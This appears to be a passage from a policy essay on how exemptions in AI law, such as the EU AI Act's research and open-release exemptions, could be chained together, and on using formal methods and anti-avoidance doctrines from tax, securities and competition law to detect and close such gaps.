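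The team with the recruitment system would then owe the usual high-risk duties, including risk management for as long as the system was in use. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules reach €15 million, and authorities can fine public bodies such as universities. Few research groups have the money or staff to comply. A company's research unit can't always avoid the Act by keeping a model private. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

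Much depends on the meaning of "commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, this is decided case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies a product, who they are and what they intend. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists is excluded. A court could reason that a professor who uploads one model is closer to a hobbyist than to a software company. Wernick and Meding think the term should be read more broadly here, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety and expressly applies to public authorities. They argue that excluding universities simply because they don't seek profit would defeat much of the Act's purpose. Their reading is plausible but not the only one, and no court has ruled on it.

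They answer three other objections. The first is that EU law protects freedom of science, and they reply that the legislators chose to protect it through exemptions that don't account for publication. The second is that the Act resembles product safety law, which normally covers finished goods. They reply that an AI system may keep changing after release and so may never be finished. The third is that some research is too dangerous to publish. They agree, but argue that rules designed for manufacturers are a poor way to identify it.

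Wernick and Meding estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will affect research, by analogy with the EU's data protection law, which created difficulties for medical research. They concede that universities are an unlikely target for enforcement. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers incidents at AI laboratories rather than academic publishing. But Wernick and Meding worry that university lawyers will advise against publishing long before a regulator objects.

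Stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*. They want the Commission to state when academic publishing triggers the Act and whether a research-only licence protects the person who released the model.

This reading would also break the chain Castro described, from academic research through open release to commercial use, because publication would end the research exemption and the developer couldn't carry it into the open release. But the university team would also lose its exemption by publishing. Wernick and Meding recognise this problem, and say any relief for academic publishing shouldn't let companies escape a provider's obligations.

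### Reading a bill as its enforcer would

Legislative red teaming means reading a bill as an adversary would, to find out how someone could avoid or abuse it. Neil Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) applied this method to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety protocol and take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He treated the enforcer as the adversary, drawing on public choice theory, which assumes that officials respond to incentives like anyone else. Prosecutors' incentives favour large defendants and cases they can win.

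In his first scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends a faulty update to millions of computers in California, which then fail to start. A small subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built partly on a large AI model, and the tool missed the error. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman whose home dialysis machine stops working suffers severe kidney damage.

The prosecutor pursues the model's developer rather than the subcontractor, which has little money. The damage is below the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity". The developer has filed all the right documents, so the prosecutor searches them for missteps and argues that the accident itself shows a lack of reasonable care. The company may well settle even if it thinks it would win, and then no court would decide what the bill's terms mean. Chilson reports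 that the FTC settles the overwhelming majority of its comparable cases, usually with conditions that last twenty years.

In the second scenario, an official deliberately uses the law to try to stop AI development. The law only requires a company to send in its safety protocol, but the official opens an investigation into whether the protocol is adequate, demands more information and perhaps seeks a court order to halt work in the meantime. The agency might also issue guidance that reasonable care rules out open release. Each of these steps relies on a power that sounds modest in the text of the law.

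Chilson had opposed the bill from the start, and he chose scenarios that suited his case. He conceded that the final wording gave developers a better chance of showing they weren't responsible for an accident, but expected prosecutors to pursue them anyway. He also predicted compliance costs in the tens of millions of dollars and delays of three to six months. The bill was vetoed, so those predictions were never tested. His scenarios show what an enforcer could attempt, but not how often one would try or whether a judge would allow it.

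An earlier version of SB 1047 also covered models with "similar performance" to the largest ones. This would have helped to close a gap, because a developer couldn't have escaped the bill by building an equally capable model with less computing power. But it could also have let officials reach much smaller developers, so Chilson welcomed the amendment that removed it.

A reviewer who looked only for loopholes would have wanted to keep that clause, and would have approved of "comparable severity" too. Such a reviewer treats every problem as a missing duty, so the only available fixes are to add duties or widen someone's discretion. The broad anti-avoidance powers that some lawyers favour would easily pass this kind of review. A fairer reviewer would also list people the legislature meant to leave alone, such as a student publishing a thesis model, and test whether a determined official could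 apply the rules to them. Legislators would then at least know when closing a loophole would also expose those people to regulation.

### Did anyone choose the combination?

People who want the gaps closed can accept nearly all of this and still object to the word "deliberate", because intending each exemption doesn't necessarily mean intending their combined effect. A legislature may have good reasons for both a research exemption and an open-source exemption, and approve them without anyone asking what happens when a developer uses one after the other.

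Wernick and Meding's account of the drafting supports this reply, although they use it to argue for more protection. The Commission's original impact assessment didn't examine the effect on academic research. Critics faulted early drafts for lacking research exemptions, and legislators added them during negotiations. If nobody thought carefully about how those exemptions fit with publishing, they may be too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

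According to Hacker and colleagues, the European Parliament's draft would have required the provider of a general-purpose model to help any company that built the model into a high-risk system. That duty disappeared when the negotiators moved the rules on such models to a new chapter. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model must now show that the tool complies, but the Act gives it no right to the information it may need from the model's provider. The Act requires a written agreement between them but, on Hacker and colleagues' reading, doesn't compel real cooperation. If the model is open, its provider is also exempt from preparing the usual documentation for companies that build on it.

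Here an exemption and an omission together leave a duty with a company that may be unable to fulfil it. Hacker and colleagues would restore the duty to cooperate and limit the documentation exemption to small and medium-sized providers. They call the missing duty a loophole, but its disappearance during a reorganisation doesn't prove that it was an accident, since someone may have argued for dropping it.

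Legislative records can sometimes settle such questions. Successive drafts show when a clause was added or removed but seldom why, so written comments are more useful. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 member states on one draft of the amending law. A researcher could search papers like this for any government that asked how two exemptions would work together. They could also check the records of the committees listed in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), two of which deliberated jointly and three of which gave opinions.

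The strongest evidence that a gap is deliberate would be a document that described how the exemptions combine, written before the legislature decided to keep the text. California's legislature came close to this for a single exemption when it acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might become dangerous and left them for later legislation. A record that doesn't mention the combination is much weaker evidence either way, because negotiators may have missed it, discussed it in a meeting without public minutes, or thought it too obvious to mention.

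## The case for checking rules the way software is checked

Drafters could search for harmful combinations of exemptions before a law passes, rather than wait for someone in a negotiation to ask how two exemptions would work together. Engineers do a similar search for faults in software that must not fail. They describe the program in a precise formal language and write down a *property*, a statement of what must always or never happen. A computer then searches for a case that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers repair the program and search again, because a repair can cause new faults. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, hope that legislatures will come to use such methods while they are still writing a law.

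The best reason to check rules by computer is the number of combinations. Yew and colleagues list about fifteen avoidance strategies, and the order in which they are used can matter when a model passes from one developer to another. Fifteen strategies make 2,730 ordered sequences of three. A committee could discuss a few dozen of these at most, but a computer can check them all if someone first writes the rules in a form it can process.

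### General rules and exceptions

Statutes are awkward to turn into ordinary computer code because they state the general rule first and qualify it later, while programmers usually handle the special cases first and leave the general case until last. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses section 121 of the US tax code as an example. Its first paragraph lets people leave the profit from selling their main home out of their taxable income. Later paragraphs cap the untaxed profit at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraw the whole benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

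*Default logic* is a formal way to write such rules. A default has a condition, a conclusion and a list of exceptions. If the condition holds and no known fact triggers an exception, the conclusion follows. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, just as news of an earlier house sale overturns the conclusion that a profit is tax-free.

Merigoux and colleagues built the programming language Catala on this logic. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code for each paragraph next to its text. A rule has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j : c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, j is the condition and c is the conclusion. It can produce four results:

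- If exactly one exception applies, its answer replaces c.
- If no exception applies and j is true, the answer is c.
- If no exception applies and j is false, the result is *empty*, which means that the rule gives no answer.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the result is a *conflict*, even when their answers are the same.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) interprets a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap in it.

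Goutagny and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20%. Households that earn $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. In Catala's notation, the rate is ⟨income ≤ $10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | true : 20%⟩. Each exception is clear by itself, but a poor household with three children qualifies for both, and the law doesn't determine which rate it should pay.

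Their program, CUTECat, finds that household automatically. It starts with an arbitrary household, calculates the tax and records which conditions led to the result. It then reverses one of those conditions and asks a *solver*, a program that finds values to fit a set of conditions, for a household that meets the new set. It continues until it has tried every combination that can occur. The simplified tax needs four households:

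| Income | Children | Rules that apply | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Low income (10%) | $0 |
| $0 | 3 | Low income (10%) and large family (15%) | Conflict |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | General rate (20%) | $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Large family (15%) | $1,500 |

The program can't determine what the second household should pay. Goutagny and colleagues leave that decision to lawyers, who might choose 10% on the principle that an ambiguity should favour the citizen. A programmer then gives the low-income exception priority, and the next run produces an answer for that household.

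### The search of French housing benefits

The largest law available in Catala was the French housing benefits system, which took up 19,655 lines including the legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases from it in 6 hours and 37 minutes of processor time on a desktop computer.

It found one conflict. The rules treat people who share a flat differently from people who rent a single bedroom, and someone who shares a bedroom with roommates falls under both. Merigoux had already noticed this while writing the code. He asked the public bodies responsible, but they thought the situation was unlikely to arise and gave no ruling.

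So the search found nothing new in the law, but that is only weak evidence against the method. The code was mature and the law was in force, so people had probably already fixed the obvious faults in both. To see what CUTECat might miss, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in the code by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. At that speed, drafters could check every amendment as they wrote it.

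The program has limits even for benefits law. It only partly handles dates and lists, so it can miss faults that depend on them. It also generates households that can't exist, such as one located overseas but assigned to a housing zone that includes no overseas territories. Someone who knows the law has to rule these out.

Other work in this field has mainly found faults in software. Merigoux and colleagues reported a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) instead says that the Catala version matched the official simulator and that the rule was missing from OpenFisca, a separate simulator. *Law And Order* (2026) describes an automatic loop that runs an encoded tax form on test cases, finds the calculations that disagree with the written instructions, corrects them and repeats. All of this work treats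 the law as the standard the code has to match, whereas people who worry about exemption chains suspect that the law itself is at fault.

### Why a chain would pass this test

CUTECat looks for cases in which the rules fail to produce a single answer. In an exemption chain, the rules do produce a single answer for each party, that the party is exempt, and so nobody has a duty. There is no gap of the kind Heydari and Leowald describe, where a rule gives no answer.

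Catala would flag some overlaps, because it treats two exemptions that apply at once as a conflict. For example, someone who lightly modifies a small model and publishes it openly might qualify for two exemptions. But the drafters would resolve the conflict by ranking one exemption above the other, and the person would still be exempt. Catala would find no conflict when a model leaves one exemption before it enters the next, because the two never apply at once.

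The planted faults have the same limitation. Each left a case with either no answer or two answers. None involved rules that worked as written but still defeated the law's purpose, so the perfect score is not evidence that the check can find chains of exemptions.

A chain also unfolds over time, which makes it harder to test. Each test case in CUTECat describes one household in one situation, while a chain involves several people, each of whom starts from a situation that someone else created. Goutagny and colleagues could leave loops out of their search because benefit calculations don't contain any, but the supply of AI models does contain one, since the same law applies again whenever a model changes hands. A programmer could write a fixed number of handovers into one test case, but that would be a limited form of a different method.

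### Searching sequences

*Model checking* is an automatic search of every state that a system can reach. The "model" is a simplified description of the system, not an AI model. It consists of states, which record how things stand at one moment, and transitions, which are steps from one state to another. The checker tests the property in each state. If the property fails anywhere, the checker returns a *counterexample*, the sequence of steps that leads from the start to the failure. An exemption chain has the same form, with unregulated deployment as the failure.

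Computer security specialists adopted the method to find exploit chains. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, describes how security teams used to draw these chains by hand, often on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. This was slow, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred points.

Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing in 2002, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reproduce in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Their example network had two computers behind a firewall, one of which held a database. They listed four things an intruder could do, with the conditions each required and the changes it caused. The property they checked was AG(¬unsafe), where "AG" means "in every state the system can reach" and "¬" means "not". The network satisfies this property if an intruder can never put it in an unsafe state. They counted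 a state as unsafe if the intruder had full control of the database computer and had set off no alarm.

An ordinary checker stops at the first counterexample. Sheyner and colleagues changed theirs to return an *attack graph*, a diagram of every route to an unsafe state. On one route, the intruder took over the first computer, made the second computer trust it, logged in from one to the other and then took full control. They pointed out that such a login is usually legitimate and became part of an attack only because of the steps before and after it. Similarly, a university's publication of a research model can be legitimate by itself and still be part of a route to unregulated deployment. A checker can find such a route because it tests where the whole sequence of steps leads.

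The graph also helped them decide where to put alarms. In a modified version of the example, an intruder had a 20% chance of succeeding undetected. A monitor on the database computer would reduce this to 16%, and a monitor on the connection between the two computers would reduce it to 2.5%. They chose the underlying probabilities arbitrarily, so only the method applies to AI law. Regulators could likewise use a graph of the possible exemption chains to find which single notification, such as a notice when a research model is first published, would reveal the most chains.

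Large systems can have more states than any computer can search. The program checked Sheyner and colleagues' small network in about five seconds. When they added two computers and four more kinds of attack, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) cites this run as evidence that model checking scales badly, and describes how later tools gained speed by switching to logic programming. But the checking itself took only five of the 120 minutes, and the program spent the rest building the complete graph. Drafters who only wanted to know whether a chain existed wouldn't need that graph.

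Model checking has been applied to at least one real law. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023) uses Regulation 561, the EU's rules on how long lorry and bus drivers may work. A case under this law is a sequence of minutes, each spent driving, doing other work or resting, so a full week is a sequence of 10,080 minutes. A checker can test whether a given sequence is legal. It can also test whether any legal sequence exists, which matters because people should be able to comply with a law. The paper also raises the question of whether a certain type of behaviour can ever be legal. For AI law, that could be "an untested model reaches the public". The driving rules are easier to check, however, because they apply to one driver with a recording device, whereas a chain passes through several organisations.

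### The search for profitable sequences in tax law

The closest precedent for a search of this kind comes from tax. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translates about a dozen provisions of US, European, Dutch, British and Bermudan law into formal rules. Each state of the simulation records where each company in a group is based, where its managers are, who owns it, and who owns or rents a patent. From any state, the group can set up a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it, if the law of the country concerned allows it.

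They then had the program search these steps for plans that left the group with more money after tax. It favoured short plans at first and increasingly favoured profitable ones later. They also kept the average plans for comparison.

Every plan the researchers compared earned the same revenue in the same four countries: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. If the law treated equivalent businesses equally, the plans should have had nearly the same profits after tax. But when the researchers ranked the plans by profit, the figures fell in sharp steps, which suggested that a few distinct legal structures were responsible. The most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times per plan, while no other group used either more than 0.6 times.

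A second program searched the most profitable plans for a shared pattern. In the pattern it found, an Irish company with managers in Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This arrangement is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

The result shows that a program can assemble a multi-step scheme from separately written rules without a description of the scheme, which a search for exemption chains would need to do. It doesn't show that such a search can discover an unknown loophole, because the researchers chose the scheme in advance, encoded the laws it depended on, and told the second program which countries to look at.

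The pattern was also an imperfect guide to who was avoiding tax. About one in six of the plans it flagged were on the compliant side of the researchers' profit threshold. It probably also missed about a third of the avoidance plans. That estimate assumes the published sensitivity (0.994) and specificity (0.670) were swapped, because the other published scores are consistent only if they were. A law based on this pattern would have restricted some compliant companies and missed some that were avoiding tax. Fratrič and colleagues allow for this in their theory by measuring a new restriction as the welfare gained from the avoidance it stops minus the welfare lost from the compliant behaviour it stops. They warn that the result can be negative.

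Tax law suits this kind of search better than AI law does. The program can try to maximise money, and Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that tax software works because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers. He adds that any illegal results mostly come from how people sort real events into accounting categories. AI law depends heavily on categories such as "research". Even for tax, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) questions whether such simulations can scale, because encoding just a few sections takes so much work. There are separate questions about whether anyone can translate real AI laws accurately enough, and whether language models could search the original text instead.

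### An invented statute

A small invented statute shows how the method would work on exemptions. Anyone who supplies an AI model to someone else must test it first, except in three situations:

- Researchers may share a model with other researchers for research.
- Anyone may openly release a model that took less than 100 units of compute to train.
- Anyone may supply a modified model if the modification used less than a third of the compute that went into the model they started from.

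Suppose the legislature was willing to let small models go untested but wanted someone to be accountable for every model of 100 units or more.

To search this statute, a programmer would define a state by how much compute has gone into a model, whether the public has it, and whether anyone has ever had a duty to test it. The possible steps are to train, share, release, modify and sell. The property to check is that the public never has a model of 100 units or more that nobody had a duty to test, which is written AG(¬(public ∧ compute ≥ 100 ∧ no duty)), where "∧" means "and".

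The checker would soon return a counterexample. A university trains a 90-unit model and shares it with research partners, which the research exemption allows. It later publishes the model openly, which is also allowed because 90 is less than 100. A firm downloads the model, adds 25 units of training and sells the result. The firm is exempt too, because 25 is less than a third of 90. The public now has a 115-unit model that nobody had to test. If the firm had trained a 115-unit model from scratch and sold it, it would have had to test it.

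CUTECat's kind of search would find nothing wrong here. Exactly one exemption applies at each step and gives a clear answer.

Under the same rules, a modifier can raise a model's total compute to just under four-thirds of what it was, so any open model above 75 units can pass 100 after one modification. If a second firm modifies the first firm's version, the starting model needs only more than 56.25 units (100 × (3/4)²). Total compute has no upper limit if the modifications continue, because each one can add almost a third. A drafter who pictured a single modifier might never notice this.

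The obvious repair is to count all the compute used to train the model and its ancestors. A modifier would then be exempt only if the total stayed below 100 units. The firm's total is 115, so it must test. The property holds when the programmer runs the search again with the revised rule.

### A second property, against overreach

The repaired statute has a new problem that the search didn't report. A hobbyist downloads the university's 90-unit model, adds 11 units of training to improve its Welsh, and gives the result away. The total is 101 units, so the hobbyist has the same duty to test as the firm. Under the original text, the hobbyist could have added almost 30 units and stayed exempt.

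The search missed this because the property only covered missing duties. A search with that property alone will accept any repair that adds enough duties, including one that abolishes every exemption. Chilson's red teaming exposed the same bias in people who read bills only for loopholes. The remedy is to add a second property that protects the people the legislature meant to leave alone, for example that nobody who gives away a lightly modified model ever has a duty to test it. A repair then has to satisfy both properties, and the lineage rule fails the second.

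The drafters might count the whole lineage only for people who sell models. That would exempt the hobbyist, but the first property would fail again, because the public would have a 101-unit model that nobody had to test. Or they could leave modifiers alone and lower the limit for open release from 100 units to 75, so that one light modification could never take an untested open model past 100. The university would then have to test its model before publishing it.

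| Version of the statute | Who must test when a firm sells the 115-unit model? | Who must test when a hobbyist gives away the 101-unit model? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nobody | Nobody |
| Whole lineage counts | The firm | The hobbyist |
| Whole lineage counts for sellers only | The firm | Nobody |
| Open release limited to models below 75 units | The university, before release | The university, before release |

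The last version satisfies both properties in these two cases, but a further search would find a case where it fails. Someone could modify an open 74-unit model into a 98-unit one, and someone else could modify that into a 130-unit one. The new limit also imposes a duty on a university that the original text deliberately exempted. If the legislature wants to protect universities too, it needs a third property.

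The first two properties can both hold only if somebody other than the hobbyist has a duty. If the legislature doesn't want to burden the university either, it has to give the duty to another party, such as the website that hosts the model, or accept that some hobbyists' models will go untested. The drafters have to make that choice themselves, but the search can force them to make it while the text is still easy to change.

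Security engineers face a similar trade-off, because a measure that keeps intruders out may also lock out legitimate users. Sheyner and colleagues wanted to check that a user who asked for access would always get it eventually, but they left this for later work because their tool could only check that something never happens. The legal version is easier to check because "a hobbyist never has a duty to test" has this form, as does the first property, so the same tool could check both.

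Sheyner and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of attacks that a defender must block to close every route. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They did find a quick way to get a set with no unnecessary members, though it may not be the smallest, and to favour measures that cost less. In the invented statute, the drafters could break the university-to-firm chain by narrowing any one of the three exemptions. The choice depends on how much the legislature values research, open release and small modifications, and somebody would have to put numbers on those values before a program could compare the options.

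Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, use responsibility as the property to check. They call a law *gap-free* if, whenever a bad outcome occurs, at least one party either broke the law or could have single-handedly prevented the outcome by a lawful action. They look for the gap-free law with the fewest prohibitions.

In Shi and Naumov's example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that fully protects the fish needs three prohibitions, one for each day. A gap-free law, which ensures that someone is responsible if the fish die, needs only one: factory A may not dump on the first day. Factories B and C can then each keep the fish safe by dumping on that day, so if the fish die, someone is responsible for not doing so. Without a law, no factory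 could protect the fish alone, so nobody would be responsible for their deaths. An AI law could likewise aim to ensure that someone always answers for a model, which may take fewer restrictions than preventing every untested release. Shi and Naumov's mathematics doesn't yet cover exemption chains, because it assumes that everyone acts once and at the same time. Even in that simple setting, finding the smallest law is computationally hard.

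*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a tool that checks rules for machines in fields such as transport and health care. The tool diagnoses each defect it finds. If it finds none, it produces a proof that the rules contain no defects of the kinds it looks for. Government programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany instead model legislation with visual decision trees. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), decision trees can represent the branches of a law, but proving that the rules are complete and consistent takes an encoding based on constraints.

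Such a proof covers only the steps that someone thought to include. The invented statute's model has five steps (train, share, release, modify and sell) but omits distilling one AI model from another. Even if a checker proved that no chain exists among those five, a developer could still build one using distillation.

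## The case that legal gaps need judges and broad standards

The main argument for leaving some of the work to judges is that people may take steps that nobody listed. A judge sees the arrangement after someone has built it, and can ask whether it defeats the law's purpose.

On this view, a legislature should close the gaps it can see and back up its exemptions with a *standard*, a broad test such as "reasonable care" that someone applies to the facts afterwards. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, sets in advance what is allowed. Tax, securities and competition law all have exemptions that people can combine or thresholds they can stay under, and all three have come to back these up with standards.

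### Where words run out

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the classic account of why rules leave gaps. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles, but roller skates and electric toy cars share only some of their features. A general word has clear cases and disputed ones, and whoever applies the rule has to choose how to treat the disputed ones. Hart called this *open texture*. Further definitions reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they use general words too.

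Hart traced the problem to two human limits: legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so their aims are incomplete. In his example, the people who banned vehicles from a park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving there, but not whether it mattered more than a child's fun in a toy car, because that question hadn't come up. Hart conceded that legislators could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine. A model checker works in a world like that, which a programmer has made finite by listing the steps.

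"Research" in AI law is an open-textured word. It clearly covers a university team that tests a model and then deletes it, but it may not cover a company laboratory that publishes a model and hopes to sell something based on it later. Default logic can rank a research exemption above a duty, but it can't determine whether a project is research. A legislature could fix the meaning by listing institutions, much as New York does with accredited universities. Hart objected that fixing a word's meaning decides future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

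Open texture gives judges a choice only in marginal cases, but every step of an exemption chain may fall in the core of a rule's meaning. The university really was doing research, and the hobbyist's licence really was open. To stop such a chain, a judge needs permission to look past clear words. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought judges already had it. Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller imagined a war memorial made from a working truck. A truck is obviously a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the park's ban on vehicles covered it without asking what the ban was for. Most legal systems have developed specific doctrines for looking past the wording.

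### Katz's argument from voting

In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) and the book *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011), Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that most loopholes arise because the law weighs several criteria at once, and that they would survive even perfect drafting. He rejects the usual explanation, which is that a rule's wording doesn't quite match its purpose.

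The argument starts from voting. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) retells Katz's story of a law school that wants to fine professors €100 for each day they are late with their marking. The staff fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | €1,000 | €100 | No fine |
| Moderates | €100 | No fine | €1,000 |
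| Conservatives | No fine | €1,000 | €100 |

Two-thirds of the staff prefer a €100 fine to none. A professor who is always late proposes an amendment raising the fine to €1,000. The radicals and conservatives vote for the amendment, and then the moderates and conservatives reject the amended proposal. The staff end up with no fine, although nobody broke a rule or changed their mind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting system meeting a few modest conditions has problems of this kind, unless one voter dictates the result.

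Katz then treats legal principles as voters. The law of self-defence combines a right to stand one's ground with a principle against disproportionate harm. Most jurisdictions follow the second principle and forbid killing an attacker if the victim can safely retreat, but if retreat is impossible, the right prevails and killing is lawful. Someone who wants an enemy dead can therefore provoke an attack in a place with no way out. Removing the option to retreat changes whether killing is lawful, much as the €1,000 amendment changed the outcome for the €100 fine.

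Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, turned this into mathematics. They treat the law as a function L that takes the set of options a person has and returns the legal ones. In the self-defence case:

- L(kill, be killed, retreat) = {be killed, retreat}
- L(kill, be killed) = {kill, be killed}

People can manipulate a law if they can make an illegal option legal by adding or removing other options. Katz and Sandroni use a result by the economist Amartya Sen to show that a law avoids this only if the legal options are always the highest-ranked available ones in a single ranking of all possible options. They argue that no reasonable legal system has such a ranking, because a reasonable system responds to circumstances.

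Their result about combinations is the most relevant to exemptions. It concerns doctrines that nobody could manipulate individually. With at least two such doctrines and three options, no general method of combining them is safe if it follows the doctrines whenever they agree.

In one of their examples, a dishonest landowner sells the same land three times. The first buyer forgets to register the purchase. The second registers, despite knowing about the first. The third knows nothing of the first sale and registers last. The first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith. The second beats the third by registering earlier, and the third beats the first, who never registered. If the law favours the first buyer when all three go to court, a first buyer who is about to lose to the third can win by bringing the second into the case. The rules about registration and bad faith are each sensible,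 but combining them creates this problem.

In *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, a 2012 review of Katz's book, Levmore objects that principles aren't quite like voters. A single decision-maker can assign points for each criterion, add them up and get a consistent ranking, which a group of voters can't reliably do. Levmore also notes that the law often moves towards such scales. Courts once denied all compensation to accident victims who were partly at fault, and most now reduce the award in proportion to their fault.

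The theorem about combinations is also limited, because it shows only that no method is safe for every possible set of doctrines. A particular set of exemptions may still be safe, and drafters can check the set they have.

The exception for dictators also matters because, although a dictator among voters is intolerable, a legislature may want one criterion to override all the others in a narrow area. It could require testing of every model above a certain capability before release, with no exceptions. Katz and Sandroni would call this a *strict* law, meaning that it applies regardless of circumstances. They prove that only strict laws are completely safe from evasion. Such strictness might be bearable for a handful of frontier models, even though a strict law on killing would abolish self-defence.

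Katz's work also only partly supports the case for having judges police loopholes. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Katz concludes that lawyers needn't feel bad about using them. Katz and Sandroni add that anti-evasion rules tend to make people carry out the manoeuvre earlier. For instance, if the law cancels gifts that a debtor made shortly before going bankrupt, a well-advised debtor makes them sooner. And if no single ranking lies behind the law, a judge may be appealing to an overall purpose that doesn't exist. But Katz and Sandroni accept that anti-evasion rules can reduce manipulation, and a legislature can benefit from catching the worst exemption chains without eliminating them all.

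### How other fields treat combined exemptions

**US tax law.** The leading case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in a second company, and she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend.

Instead, Gregory set up a third company on 18 September 1928. Three days later, the original company transferred the shares to it under a provision that exempted corporate reorganisations from tax. Three days after that, Gregory dissolved the new company, received the shares and sold them for $133,333.33. On the tax return, Gregory subtracted $57,325.45 as their cost and reported the remaining $76,007.88 as a capital gain, which was taxable at a lower rate.

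Every step fitted the wording of the statute, but the court ignored the new company because it had no business purpose and existed only to pass on the shares. Gregory therefore owed tax on a dividend of $133,333.33.

The *step transaction doctrine* grew out of cases like this one. It lets a court treat several steps as one, and judges use three versions of the test:

- **Binding commitment:** when the first step happened, someone was already legally bound to take the later ones.
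- **End result:** the steps were parts of a single plan, intended from the start to reach a particular outcome.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

*Heyen v. United States* (1991) came closer to an exemption chain. Gifts of up to $10,000 a year to any one person were then free of gift tax. An elderly woman gave blocks of shares, each worth slightly less than that, to more than two dozen people, most of whom passed them on to her family. An appeals court ruled that the shares were taxable gifts to the family.

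Congress wrote the related *economic substance doctrine* into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing federal income tax. The penalty for failing this test is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

**Securities law.** A US company that offers shares to the public must normally register the offering and publish detailed information. Small and private offerings are exempt, so a company might divide one large public offering into several exempt ones. *Integration* means treating those offerings as one, which may then fit no exemption. From 1962 the Securities and Exchange Commission used five questions to decide when to do this, including whether the offerings belonged to a single financing plan and raised money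 for the same general purpose.

Its current Rule 152, in force since 2021, requires the company to show on the particular facts that each offering is registered or exempt. Offerings more than 30 days apart generally count as separate, which gives honest companies a rule they can rely on. But that protection doesn't cover a plan or scheme to evade registration, even if the company has technically complied.

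**EU law.** In *Halifax* (2006), a bank wanted to build call centres. Because most banking services are exempt from value added tax, banks can't reclaim most of the tax on what they buy. Halifax could reclaim less than 5%, so it routed the building work through subsidiaries that could reclaim everything. The EU's Court of Justice applied its *abuse of rights* principle, which has two conditions. The arrangement must formally satisfy the rules but produce an advantage contrary to their purpose, and objective factors must show that its essential aim was to obtain that advantage. If both hold, the authorities treat the transactions as if the abuse had not happened. The court added that a finding of abuse can't by itself justify a penalty, which would need a clear legal basis.

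**Digital markets.** The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms. One of its thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with 60 million users might split its service into two with 30 million each to stay below that threshold. Article 13 forbids such splits and lets the Commission regulate the company anyway. It also forbids regulated companies to undermine their obligations through contracts, commercial terms or technical design. Unlike the tax doctrines, which judges developed over decades, this clause was in the law from the start.

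These tests would work well against a single AI company that planned the whole chain. Suppose a company set up a research institute, had it publish a model and then took the model back as a product. The end-result test would apply, and both conditions of *Halifax* would be met.

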